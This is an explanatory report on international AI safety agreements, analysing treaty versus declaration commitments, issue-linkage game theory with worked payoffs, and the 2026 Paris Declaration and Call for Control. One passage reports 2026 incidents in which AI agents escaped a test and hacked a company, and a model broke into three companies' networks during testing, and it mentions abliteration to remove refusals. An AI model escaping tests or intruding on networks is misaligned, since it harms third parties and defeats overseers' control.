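# How multilateral AI safety agreements combine technical, security and economic commitments

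## What AI safety agreements commit states to

In international agreements on AI safety, governments, sometimes together with companies, set out how they will handle the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The first came in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first global AI safety summit, and governments have added more every year since. Many of the agreements concern frontier models, AI models at or near the highest level of general capability of their time. The most commonly cited dangers are misuse, for instance in cyberattacks or in making biological and chemical weapons, and the loss of human control over AI systems.

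States make technical, security and economic commitments in AI safety agreements. A government might promise to test models, to protect the supply chains for AI chips, or to share computing power with poorer countries. It can make all of these commitments in one agreement, but so far governments have mostly spread them over several, with different partners in each.

### Technical, security and economic commitments

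A technical commitment is a promise about how developers or governments test AI models, document them, report on them or shut them down. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government's copy of a text that nine governments and nine companies signed in November 2026, contains a fairly clear one. The signatories "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format", where an evaluation is a test of what a model can do and how it can go wrong. An outsider could check later whether they had published anything, but each signatory presumably decides for itself which findings are too sensitive to publish.

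Security commitments are promises to protect or restrict chips, model weights, infrastructure or sensitive knowledge, or to limit military use. Model weights are the numbers that training produces; whoever copies them has the model. The San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, offers an example from the same month. Its ten signatories affirm that "the safeguarding of these sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is a shared endeavor". The definitions behind that sentence are very wide. Sensitive technologies include any goods, software or knowledge essential to AI supply chains whose theft would give a hostile actor a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure takes in ports and logistics networks. But the signatories drew up no list of chips and agreed on no particular safeguard, so it would be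 hard to catch anyone breaking the clause. (The declaration refers throughout to "super intelligence", or SI, the US government's term for advanced AI in its 2026 diplomatic texts. A footnote explains that for some participants the term just refers to artificial intelligence.)

The third kind, the economic commitment, is a promise to grant or withhold trade, investment, computing power, funding or other benefits. Its wording is even weaker. The Council of the European Union circulated the text of its *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) days before a summit in New Delhi. The clause that comes closest to promising access reads, "we recognize the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources". It doesn't oblige anyone to provide anything. A stronger commitment would name an amount of computing power, a supplier and a recipient.

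Security and economic commitments are hard to separate when they concern chips. An export control, which requires legal permission to sell a sensitive good abroad, both protects a technology and withholds trade. The best way to classify such a rule is by its purpose. It is a security measure if a government restricts a chip to keep it from a rival, and an economic one if the government offers or refuses the chip to encourage good behaviour.

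An AI safety agreement can mention many topics without committing its parties to act on them. In the Paris text, developers "commit" to disclose the capabilities and known risks of their models and to build in ways of shutting them down, but they only "recognize" the importance of real-time monitoring. Governments "commit" to give whistleblowers confidential channels but only "recognize the need" for laws on who pays after large-scale damage.

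### Treaties, declarations and company pledges

A firm verb creates a legal duty only in a legally binding document, such as a treaty. A treaty is an agreement between states under international law, and its parties are legally bound to each other to carry it out. If one of them breaks it, the others can demand that it stop and repair the damage, and after a serious enough breach they can suspend their own obligations. No world police force enforces treaties. A treaty usually takes effect for a state only after the state has signed it and then formally consented, often after a vote in parliament. It binds companies only through the laws that those states then pass.

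The one prominent AI treaty of this sort is a framework convention that deals with AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted it in May 2024. Canada signed in February 2025, joining 12 other early signatories, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Canada signs Council of Europe AI convention to address global risks*.

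A political declaration creates no legal duty, so a government that ignores one risks at most its reputation. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (September 2026), 22 political leaders ask companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but the word "mandatory" has no legal force there. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, sets no technical thresholds and creates no global testing regime. Governments would have to negotiate all of that separately.

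Diplomats sometimes describe declarations as "politically binding", which can mislead newcomers because it does not mean legally binding. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) uses the phrase for one of two possible outcomes of the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The other is a legally binding protocol. The expert group in those talks has worked since 2017, and its latest mandate is to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the result will be law. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to start negotiating an instrument but did not specify its form. Leaving the form open lets states that disagree about it keep working on the content, but they must do so without knowing whether it will be legally binding.

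Companies can also make pledges. On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each firm is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team that ensures the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports and sees that the firm fixes problems. Trump called the pact "morally binding". According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), it contains no penalties and doesn't specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. The signatories say it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until a legislature does so, a firm can abandon its pledge without legal consequences unless an existing law, such as one against deceiving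 customers, covers what it did. The same is true when companies sign beside a head of government, as nine did in Paris.

How binding an agreement is does not determine how much it demands, so ranking these documents by legal force alone would be a mistake. The White House Accord has no legal force, yet its four measures are more concrete than many treaty articles. A framework convention is legally binding, but it sets general duties and procedures and leaves detailed obligations to later protocols.

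### Three ways of combining commitments

The easiest way to combine different kinds of commitments is to list them in one text without linking them, as the New Delhi declaration does with technical, security and economic subjects. The declaration covers the security of AI systems under "Secure and Trusted AI", along with the Trusted AI Commons, a shared platform of tools and benchmarks for testing. It covers access to the means of building AI under "Democratizing AI Resources", along with a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The platform and the charter are both voluntary, and neither depends on the other, so a government could endorse the declaration and ignore the Trusted AI Commons without affecting its standing under the charter.

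A simple test for a link between headings is whether removing one would change anyone's position under the others. Removing a heading from the New Delhi text would not change anyone's position.

The second method is to make one commitment a condition of another, which scholars of international relations call issue linkage. For example, if country A wants advanced chips and country B wants to hear about dangerous AI incidents in A, they could agree that B will license chip sales to A only in years when A has filed its incident reports. The chip clause would then make no sense without the reporting clause. An agreement can also require states to accept every part of it in order to join. A package agreement is one whose different kinds of commitment depend on one another. The New Delhi, Paris and San Francisco texts contain no conditions like these.

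The third method is parallel tracks, in which the same parties negotiate several issues at the same time without formally making one depend on another. The San Francisco signatories may be about to do this. They resolved to establish working groups, and the five proposed cover pro-innovation policy, the adoption of AI in key sectors, supply chain cooperation, safe harbours and supply chain security hubs, and AI security and resilience. If the security group stalled, the adoption group could continue. A delegation can still hint in one group that its cooperation depends on progress in another, but unlike under linkage, nothing in writing entitles it to hold back.

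An agreement has parallel tracks only if the same parties take part in all of them. Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on AI supply chains from which the San Francisco text grew, does not qualify because its founding declaration and its statement on AI opportunity are separate agreements with different memberships. ITIF (2026) counted 25 signatories to the declaration by August 2026 and 35 to the statement.

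### From Bletchley to San Francisco

The main texts and meetings, in order:

- November 2023: 28 governments and the EU, with both the United States and China among them, signed the Bletchley Declaration on shared AI risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit*.
- May 2024: AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- May 2024: the Council of Europe adopted its AI convention.
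- February 2025: the Paris AI Action Summit closed with the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which covers civil uses only.
- December 2025: seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration on supply chains.
- February 2026: 91 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, by the count in CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*.
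- June 2026: the United States and 34 other countries signed Pax Silica's AI opportunity statement, which favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).
- July 2026: the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva, for all 193 member states.
- July 2026: 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese proposal.
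- 21 September 2026: leaders launched the Call for Control.
- 29 September 2026: six companies signed the White House Accord.
- 9 November 2026: governments and companies signed the Paris Declaration, which its French hosts published as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).
- 15 November 2026: ten Pax Silica participants signed the San Francisco Declaration.

The last two agreements were signed six days apart. Nine governments made mainly technical commitments in Paris, and ten made mainly security commitments in San Francisco. Only Japan and the United Kingdom signed both. The United States signed only the San Francisco agreement, and China signed neither.

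### Two tests of an agreement

Any design for an AI agreement has to get the states that matter to join and then keep their commitments.

Which states an agreement needs depends on what it commits them to do. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. An agreement on testing frontier models that includes neither country therefore leaves out most of that computing power. An agreement to protect the chip supply chain needs more participants, because it must include the places that make chips and chipmaking machines. Taiwan, the leading maker of advanced chips, has endorsed the Pax Silica principles through a separate joint statement.

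The Bletchley Declaration did well on participation, since both the United States and China signed it. Its effect is much harder to judge, because the signatories mostly resolved to study risks together and to build up safety testing at home, in ways that could differ by country. The declaration had little depth, the usual term for how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. States can comply fully with a shallow agreement without changing anything, so a good compliance record has to be judged against what the agreement required.

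Modest texts don't always attract signatures. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the 2025 Paris statement, which was a political declaration. According to The Standard, a British government spokesperson complained that it did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain may have had other reasons that it preferred not to give. But if this one is even partly true, a broader agreement that dealt more fully with national security might have been easier for Britain to join.

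## Why states tie issues together, and when it backfires

Adding a subject to an agreement can attract signatories, as it might have done with Britain in Paris, or drive them away. Scholars have studied both effects since the 1970s.

An agreement has to meet two conditions. Each state must expect to do better inside the agreement than outside it (the participation condition), and each member must expect to lose more from breaking the agreement than it would gain (the compliance condition). Issue linkage can help with both, but through different mechanisms, so a link that persuades a state to sign may do little to make it comply.

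Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most of the famous linkages of their day looked like attempts by strong countries to use their bargaining power on one issue to win concessions on another. President Nixon, for example, got Japan to limit its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since the Second World War. But Tollison and Willett also drew on the economics of exchange to explain how linkage can benefit both sides. If two countries have different priorities, each can concede on the issue it cares less about, and both gain.

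### Offsetting losses so that states join

Suppose state A leads in AI and controls the supply of advanced chips, which state B wants. A proposes a safety standard under which both states test their frontier models and report incidents. The standard is worth +4 to A. B gains 2 from the lower risk of accidents but loses 3 to testing, reporting and delay, for a net value of −1. B proposes that A give it access to the chips, which is worth +3 to B and −1 to A, because A gives up part of its lead.

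| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard alone | +4 | −1 |
| Chip access alone | −1 | +3 |
| Both together | +3 | +2 |

State B would veto the standard on its own and state A would veto the chip sales on their own, but both would sign a package containing the two. The standard is worth 3 to the two states combined and chip access is worth 2. Linking the issues here doesn't increase the total of 5, but distributes it so that neither state loses.

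This arithmetic works only if neither part affects the other's value, which is questionable for AI. B could use its new chips to train more dangerous models. If that extra danger lowered the package's value to A by more than 3, A would veto the package too.

A could also pay B between 1 and 4 to adopt the standard, which would leave both better off. But *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi, 2018), a survey of the research, points out that governments rarely use cash this way. A legislature would probably find chip exports easier to approve than a payment to a rival.

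The numbers in the table represent governments' beliefs, which can change. In *Why Collaborate?*, Haas (1980) argued that new knowledge changes what states want and which issues they think belong together. He distinguished tactical linkage, where negotiators join unrelated issues for bargaining, from substantive linkage, where they join issues because they understand them to be connected. Chips and AI safety are substantively connected because training a frontier model takes many advanced chips. But Haas noted that when governments first discuss an international regime, experts tend to disagree about the facts and the goals. If B came to think accidents were more likely, its benefit from the standard might rise from 2 to 4, and it would sign without being offered chips. A package is therefore most useful while states still disagree about the danger.

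A state may also join because its partners have made staying outside worse. Conconi, following the economist Giovanni Maggi, calls this participation linkage, which means threatening sanctions in one area to bring states into an agreement in another. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did this with trade measures against non-members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) applies the idea to AI by proposing a Secure Chips Agreement that would restrict non-members' access to the most advanced chips. Members could reassess the restriction if a country came into compliance.

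Such a link can be a reward or a threat, depending on where B starts. If B has no chips, the package takes it from 0 to +2. If B already buys chips freely, it starts at +3, and A can threaten to cut it off unless it adopts the standard. B then joins because +2 inside is better than 0 outside, but it is 1 worse off than before. The package is the same in both cases, but B will presumably be more eager to escape it in the second.

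Research on climate agreements gives some idea of how rewards and threats compare. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) simulates closer ties among members ("connection") and trade sanctions against outsiders. In the simulations, sanctions alone produced a slightly larger stable coalition than connection alone, but connection gave a much higher total payoff. The two together did best on coalition size, payoff and emissions. Sanctions achieved less when members bore half of the losses they inflicted. Chip restrictions have this problem, because a country that refuses to sell chips also gives up the revenue.

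Rewards can also hurt outsiders. Conconi describes a model by Nuno Limão in which a large country offers a small one lower tariffs in return for cooperation on labour or environmental standards. The large country then has a reason to raise its tariffs on other countries, because that makes its offer more valuable. A chip exporter could have a similar reason to tighten export controls on non-members.

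The order of the talks also affects what each side gets. Conconi summarises work by Brian Copeland in which countries that export pollution-intensive goods prefer to settle free trade before negotiating over global pollution. Free trade commits them to polluting more, which strengthens their bargaining position in the later talks. B has a simpler reason to ask for its chips first. Once A has promised them unconditionally, B can turn down the safety standard and keep its +3.

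### Adding penalties so that states comply

After joining, B would do best to keep the chips and quietly skip the testing. It would still benefit from A's safety work, because a lower risk of accidents is a public good, from which nobody can exclude B. Game Theory 101's *Issue Linkage* explains that this makes free riders hard to punish directly.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the same difficulty in agreements that rely on verification features built into AI chips. In the simplest version, states would retaliate against a breach through other channels, and would likely stop verifying and complying themselves. This would make the world more dangerous for all of them, including the states that had kept to the agreement.

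Withholding chips is a better penalty because A can withhold them from B alone. Economists call a benefit that can be restricted to members of a group a club good. Carraro and Marchiori's *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations* (2004) explains that when a public good is linked to a club good, the wish to keep the club's benefits can outweigh the temptation to free-ride.

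How much this helps depends on four quantities. Suppose B cheats for one round, say a year, and so saves g = 3, the cost of the standard. A catches it with probability p and then ends the package for good, which costs B v = 2 in every later round. B also cares somewhat less about the future than about the present. It puts a weight of d on the next round, d² on the one after, and so on. The future of the package is therefore worth v × (d + d² + d³ + …) to B, which equals v × d/(1 − d). B complies if

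p × v × d/(1 − d) ≥ g

With d = 0.9, d/(1 − d) is 9, and the future of the package is worth 18 to B. B complies if 18p is at least 3, so A needs to catch only one breach in six (p ≥ 1/6). Without the chips, no detection rate would be enough, because the standard alone is worth −1 to B and B would be better off without it.

The result depends on A being willing to end the package forever, even though that would lose A 3 a round. If A suspended it for only three rounds, B would lose 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 4.9, and A would have to catch more than 60% of breaches. A more generous package lowers the share of breaches A must catch. If the chips were worth 5 to B instead of 3, v would double to 4 and the required p would halve to 1/12.

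Linking issues has no effect on compliance if the parties are alike, the issues are alike and the payoffs don't interact. Conconi reports this result, which the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston first found for firms that collude in several markets. For example, suppose a state can save 3 by cheating on either of two identical deals, each worth 2 a round. Linking the deals raises the penalty for cheating from 2 to 4 a round, but a state that will lose both deals anyway will cheat on both and save 6. Because the penalty and the saving both double, the required p stays at 1/6.

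States gain from linking issues when they join a deal that is hard to enforce to one that is easy to enforce. In *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, Spagnolo (2001) defines "slack enforcing power" as the expected loss from punishment minus the expected gain from cheating. In the example, A would save 1 by holding back the chips for a round, but B would notice at once and end a package whose future is worth 27 to A. B could use that slack to ask A for something more demanding, such as inspections of A's own laboratories, and A would still have reason to comply.

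Limão found in *Trade Policy, Cross-Border Externalities and Lobbies* that when two policies don't interact in a government's objectives, linking them strengthens cooperation on the one that is harder to enforce but weakens it on the other. A chip trade agreement that also has to enforce safety commitments might therefore open up less trade than one without them. Linkage can increase cooperation on both policies when they reinforce each other. For trade and the environment, however, Conconi notes that this requires strong cross-border pollution and governments that give little weight to lobbies for industries that compete with imports.

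Negotiators also have to decide whether to penalise outsiders or only members that break their word. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between AI developers in which skipping precautions saves time and money. Developers could commit to precautions or stay out, and only those that committed and then cheated were penalised, by being slowed down. Where skipping precautions benefits the individual developer but harms the group, this produced more safe behaviour than punishment without commitments. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, this conflict between individual and group interests arises when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%.

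When the risk of disaster is below 33%, risk-taking is better for the group in this model, and the voluntary scheme has the advantage of allowing it. But a disaster in the model destroys only the risk-taker's own winnings. If it also harmed bystanders, society would want to prevent far smaller risks, and letting developers stay out would look much worse.

### How an unrelated dispute weakens a package

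Now suppose that A and B also quarrel over steel or farm goods, and that each round there is a 0.2 chance that a trade dispute ends the whole package. The next round then has only a 0.8 chance of happening, so the weight B puts on it falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Spagnolo notes that the discount factor can include a constant chance of the game ending in this way. The future of the package is now worth about 5.1 to B, and p must be at least 0.58.

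| Chance per round that a dispute ends the package | Effective d | Value to B of the package's future | Required p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 18.0 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 5.1 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 3.4 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 2.3 | impossible |

The cost of the safety standard and the yearly value of the chips are the same in every row, but B has less reason to protect a package it expects to lose anyway. Once the chance of a dispute passes one in three, B won't comply even if a violation is certain to be detected.

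A package is therefore no more stable than its least stable part, and it is less stable than any of its parts if several of them can each bring down the whole. If two parts each had an independent 0.2 chance of breaking down, the required p would already be above 1. False accusations of cheating also make the package less stable if they can end it.

Linkage can also backfire because of domestic politics. Lohmann's *Linkage Politics* (1997) showed that when governments link punishments across domestic and international politics, cooperation at home and cooperation abroad can reinforce each other, but a breakdown at home can also trigger one abroad. For example, a fight in state A's legislature over export licences might lead state B to stop reporting incidents.

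Negotiators can reduce this risk by making the link one-way. The treaty could let A suspend chip sales when B breaches the safety standard, but send trade disputes to a separate body with no power over the package. This won't work perfectly, because Article XXI of the GATT, the main world trade agreement, lets governments restrict trade whenever they consider it necessary for their essential security interests, and advanced chips are an obvious candidate. A package might also make disputes rarer, since both sides have more to lose from them. The 0.2 in the example is an assumption, and careful drafting could lower it.

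### More vetoes, slower talks, hostages and diluted expertise

A broader agreement gives more people a reason to reject it. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) showed that adding issues can create or enlarge the range of deals that all parties would accept, but can also shrink or eliminate it. If A and B added a limit on military AI worth +1 to A and −3 to B, B's total would fall from +2 to −1, and B would reject a package it had been ready to sign.

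Negotiators can respond to objections, whether foreign or domestic, by including measures in the package that compensate the objectors. *Addressing the negative externalities of trade* discusses "flanking policies", measures that accompany a trade deal and soften its harms or address the concerns of domestic groups. An AI package might win over chipmakers, who lose from export controls, by opening other markets to them.

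Some states may still stay away. Carraro and Marchiori studied identical countries that first vote on whether to link two issues and then decide whether to sign. They found that a linked agreement never attracts more signatories than the club agreement would alone. Suppose 3 countries out of 10 would sign a safety agreement, all 10 would sign a chip agreement, and 7 would sign a linked one. Linking gains four countries for safety and loses three for chips. When benefits are fully excludable and free riders on the linked agreement do better than its members, all countries vote to link if

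S(7) − F(3) > C(10) − C(7)

where S is a member's payoff from a safety agreement of that size, F is what a free rider gets from it, and C is a member's payoff from the chip agreement. In words, a country that would have free-ridden on a small safety agreement must gain more by joining a larger one than a member loses when the chip club shrinks. Some clubs are worth more to their members when they are smaller, because members then have an edge over more outsiders. Chip access may well be like this, in which case the loss on the right-hand side could be small or even negative.

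States have even more to gain or lose when they must accept a whole package or none of it. In the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), governments agreed from the outset that members would have to accept most of the agreements as a single package. States that wanted lower tariffs therefore also had to accept rules on investment and intellectual property.

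Conconi and Perroni found that an all-or-nothing rule helps most when the environmental stakes are small beside the trade stakes and outsiders could free-ride on a partial environmental agreement. It can hinder cooperation when compliance is expensive and free-riding is limited, because a country may then prefer to stay out of everything. AI has features of both cases. Outsiders can free-ride on other countries' safety work, which favours an all-or-nothing rule, but a state that believes it is in a race will see delay as very damaging and might walk away.

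Broad talks also take longer. Each added issue or country makes bargaining harder, and Conconi thinks this can explain why trade agreements link issues more often at the regional than at the global level. Standing institutions can make bargaining easier. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, argued that states create international regimes partly because they supply information and make later agreements easier to reach. That helps AI negotiators less than it helps trade negotiators, because AI institutions are so new.

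*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes skipping the joint talks. Instead, each country passes a law that takes effect only when other countries' laws meet its conditions. In the paper's example, country A offers to cut one gigatonne of carbon for every two cut worldwide, up to 10 gigatonnes a year. Three other countries offer to cut 8 gigatonnes each if the world total reaches 30. The offers add up to 34 gigatonnes, so all four laws take effect without a treaty.

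The method can also link laws on different subjects. B could pass a law on AI incident reports that takes effect when A's law on chip licences does. In a simple simulated game, the method gave clearly better results than no negotiation, though the learning algorithm did not reach the best outcomes that theory predicts. The simulations assumed that every country obeyed its own law. So the method might help countries join sooner, but B would still need a reason to comply.

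Hostage-taking is harder to deal with. B could threaten to stop its incident reports unless A dropped an unrelated tariff, and the threat would have some force because A loses 3 a round if the package ends while B loses only 2. One safeguard is to limit retaliation, as WTO rules do by capping its size and restricting its use outside the sector where the breach occurred. Chisik and Onder (2017) found that the two limits together permit more trade liberalisation.

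Spagnolo reached the opposite conclusion, that rules against linking issues can only reduce welfare. The conclusions differ largely because the models make different assumptions about punishment. In Spagnolo's model, governments have complete information and respond to any breach by ending cooperation forever, while Chisik and Onder study penalties of limited size. Limited penalties seem more realistic for AI, since evidence about what happens inside a laboratory will often be uncertain. An AI treaty couldn't copy the WTO's restriction on cross-retaliation outright, because the threat of losing chips over a safety breach is what makes B comply. It could instead list the penalty for each kind of breach and rule out all others.

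A last worry is that generalist diplomats will end up making decisions that specialists should make. Spagnolo's own model partly supports this. In it, a single agreement can do worse than separate ones if cheating on several issues at once is especially profitable, the issues have similar amounts of slack, and linking them stops governments from handing each one to an independent agency. If agencies can stay independent under a linked agreement, cooperation does better still, because delegation makes cheating less profitable and linkage makes the penalty larger. But the model leaves out the bureaucratic burden of linkage, which is a large part of the worry.

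Haas described a similar compromise in the 1970s talks between rich and poor countries. The political scientist Robert Rothstein saw a danger in one global regime covering everything and preferred separate regimes with a shared norm. Haas wrote that the separate deals would have to interlock, so that countries that saw only disadvantages in a large package would get something in return. For A and B, this could mean that a safety institute judges B's tests, a licensing office handles A's chips, and the treaty requires the office to act on the institute's findings.

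## Technical commitments: shared tests and incident reports

A safety institute in state A can judge state B's tests only if both states agree on what the tests measure and how to run them. Governments addressed this problem in two declarations in the autumn of 2026, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September and the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security in November. Both consist almost entirely of technical commitments, and neither is legally binding.

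### What the Paris signatories promised

Official lists of the Paris Declaration's signatories differ. Government.nl lists nine governments and nine companies. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reports a statement from Canada's Prime Minister's Office that lists ten companies, four civil society groups and only six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The other three governments on Government.nl's list are Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

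The Dutch list may include governments that attended the meeting but didn't sign. Its nine governments are France and the eight others whose heads of state or government took part, according to the French presidency's account in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The British government's summary, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), doesn't mention a signature. But Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan among the first endorsers, and the text stayed open to new endorsers, so the Canadian list could be incomplete. If the six are the only signatories, no government signed both the Paris text and the San Francisco Declaration on supply chains.

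The clauses of the declaration vary a lot in strength, and the verb is usually the first clue.

| Subject | Who | Verb | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluating models and managing risk | Everyone | "are committed to establishing" | No deadline |
| Publishing test findings in a shared public repository | Everyone | "agree" | Non-sensitive findings only |
| Complying with safety standards | Everyone | "commit" | Only standards that national authorities set or recognize |
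| Disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit" | No format or deadline |
| Supporting independent evaluation | Developers | "commit" | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Mechanisms for shutting models down | Developers | "commit" | Only operations within the developer's control |
| Real-time monitoring and internal stress tests | Developers | "recognize" | |
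| Information sharing, reporting and early warning systems | Everyone | "are committed to" | No deadline or named recipient |
| Stronger arrangements for reporting serious incidents | Everyone | "recognize" | |
| A new mechanism for cooperation on incidents | Everyone | "exploring" | Scope left open |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "commit" | Concerns must rest on reasonable grounds |
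| Liability for large-scale damage | Governments | "recognize" | |

The declaration uses several of its firm verbs for things a signatory can do alone, such as disclosing risks or opening a line for whistleblowers. All the signatories commit to sharing information about incidents, but they only recognize the value of strengthening the arrangements for sharing it. Press summaries tend to miss the difference between committing and recognizing. ABC Color, for example, reported that policymakers had committed to clarify liability for large-scale damage, when they had only recognized the need to clarify it.

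The clause on independent evaluators has several loopholes. Besides the condition in the table, developers' support for outside evaluation has to be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that admits no outside evaluators today could argue that it may continue to exclude them. According to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the signatory Anthropic, had proposed a much stronger measure, in which companies would give independent evaluators access like that of employees.

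The shutdown clause is better because it covers models during training and internal use as well as after release. Some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release, when a shutdown mechanism that worked only on released products would not have helped. In July, agents built by OpenAI escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed the same month, as CNA reported, that its model Claude had broken into three companies' networks during tests because a setup mistake had left it connected to the internet.

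But the clause can't apply to models whose weights anyone may download, because the developer doesn't control the copies. Developers acknowledged a related risk, abliteration (editing a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests), but promised no particular remedy. They also acknowledged that open-weight models benefit research.

The Paris text has plenty of economic language but no economic commitment. The signatories want a predictable regulatory framework, and they want liability law to give companies "legal certainty for their economic development". They also expect credible outside evaluation to create the trust needed for wider adoption of AI. The text doesn't make companies' acceptance of scrutiny conditional on governments providing stable rules and more customers, or vice versa, although it could be read as a bargain between them. The signatories also wrote that "clear incentives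 can be used" to encourage safety, but they didn't name an incentive or anyone who would provide it.

Public investment is one way to put an economic commitment behind the Paris Declaration. Shortly before Canada signed, its government announced that it would invest $1.6 billion in Cohere, a Canadian AI company that also signed. A government could make such an investment depend on the company passing a common test.

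### The Call for Control and its proposed institution

The Call for Control came out seven weeks before the Paris Declaration, which cites it as groundwork. The President of Finland published the list of signatories at launch, which has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The list includes every government on Canada's Paris list of six except France. The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India were also absent, as The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) noted. The Call stayed open for other leaders to endorse.

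The main verb in the Call is "call for", so the leaders mostly asked others to act. They made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have "sufficient access to assess risks".
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
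- UN member states should "explore creating" an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The Call is firmer than the Paris Declaration on outside evaluators, probably because no company had to sign it. The leaders could ask for sufficient access without working out who would grant it, whereas the developers in Paris would have to carry out what they agreed to.

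The proposed institution, which would call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold, is the most ambitious idea in either text. A capability threshold is a level of ability that governments define in advance as a cause for concern, such as the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. Governments would first have to agree on the threshold and on a test for it. Someone would then have to run the test on each new model and report the result. The Call doesn't describe what would happen at the meeting.

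Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison may overstate what the body could do. The IAEA sends its own inspectors to nuclear sites, while a body that can "enable verification" might only publish methods for others to use. It would still have some value as a place for governments to meet, because if they all learn of a dangerous capability at the same time, from a source they accept, they can at least avoid arguing over whether it exists.

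The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the idea on the day of the launch (Asianet Newsable, 2026). The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). A threshold institution without the United States would depend on others to report on most of the important models.

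### How to make tests comparable

Two institutes can test the same model correctly and get such different results that a minister reading both reports might well think they were about different models. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a practice computer network on any one attempt. One institute allows a single attempt per network and reports a success rate of 20%. The other allows ten and counts a network as broken if any attempt works. If the attempts are independent, it will report about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

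Besides the number of attempts, the result depends on the version of the model, the wording of the instructions, the tools and computing time the model gets, and whether the developer's safeguards are switched on. The Paris signatories agreed to publish their findings in a standardized format, which can require institutes to state these choices so that readers can see why two results differ. For their results to match, the institutes must also make the same choices, and check that they are doing so by testing the same model separately.

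Test results still vary by chance. If a model's true success rate is 20% and an institute tests it on 50 networks, the result will usually fall between 9% and 31%. Suppose the proposed UN institution convened states whenever a model broke into more than 30% of the networks. With 50 networks, more than a quarter of tests would miss a model whose true rate was 35%. Testing on more networks would make such errors less common, as would requiring a second test whenever a result came close to the threshold.

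Governments can also keep their own tests and agree to accept each other's results. Britain and Canada are moving in this direction. Under the agreement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026), they will develop interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices, and explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. Japan may prefer something similar. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). With mutual recognition, developers could take their models to the most lenient tester, so every country would need some confidence in the weakest test it accepts.

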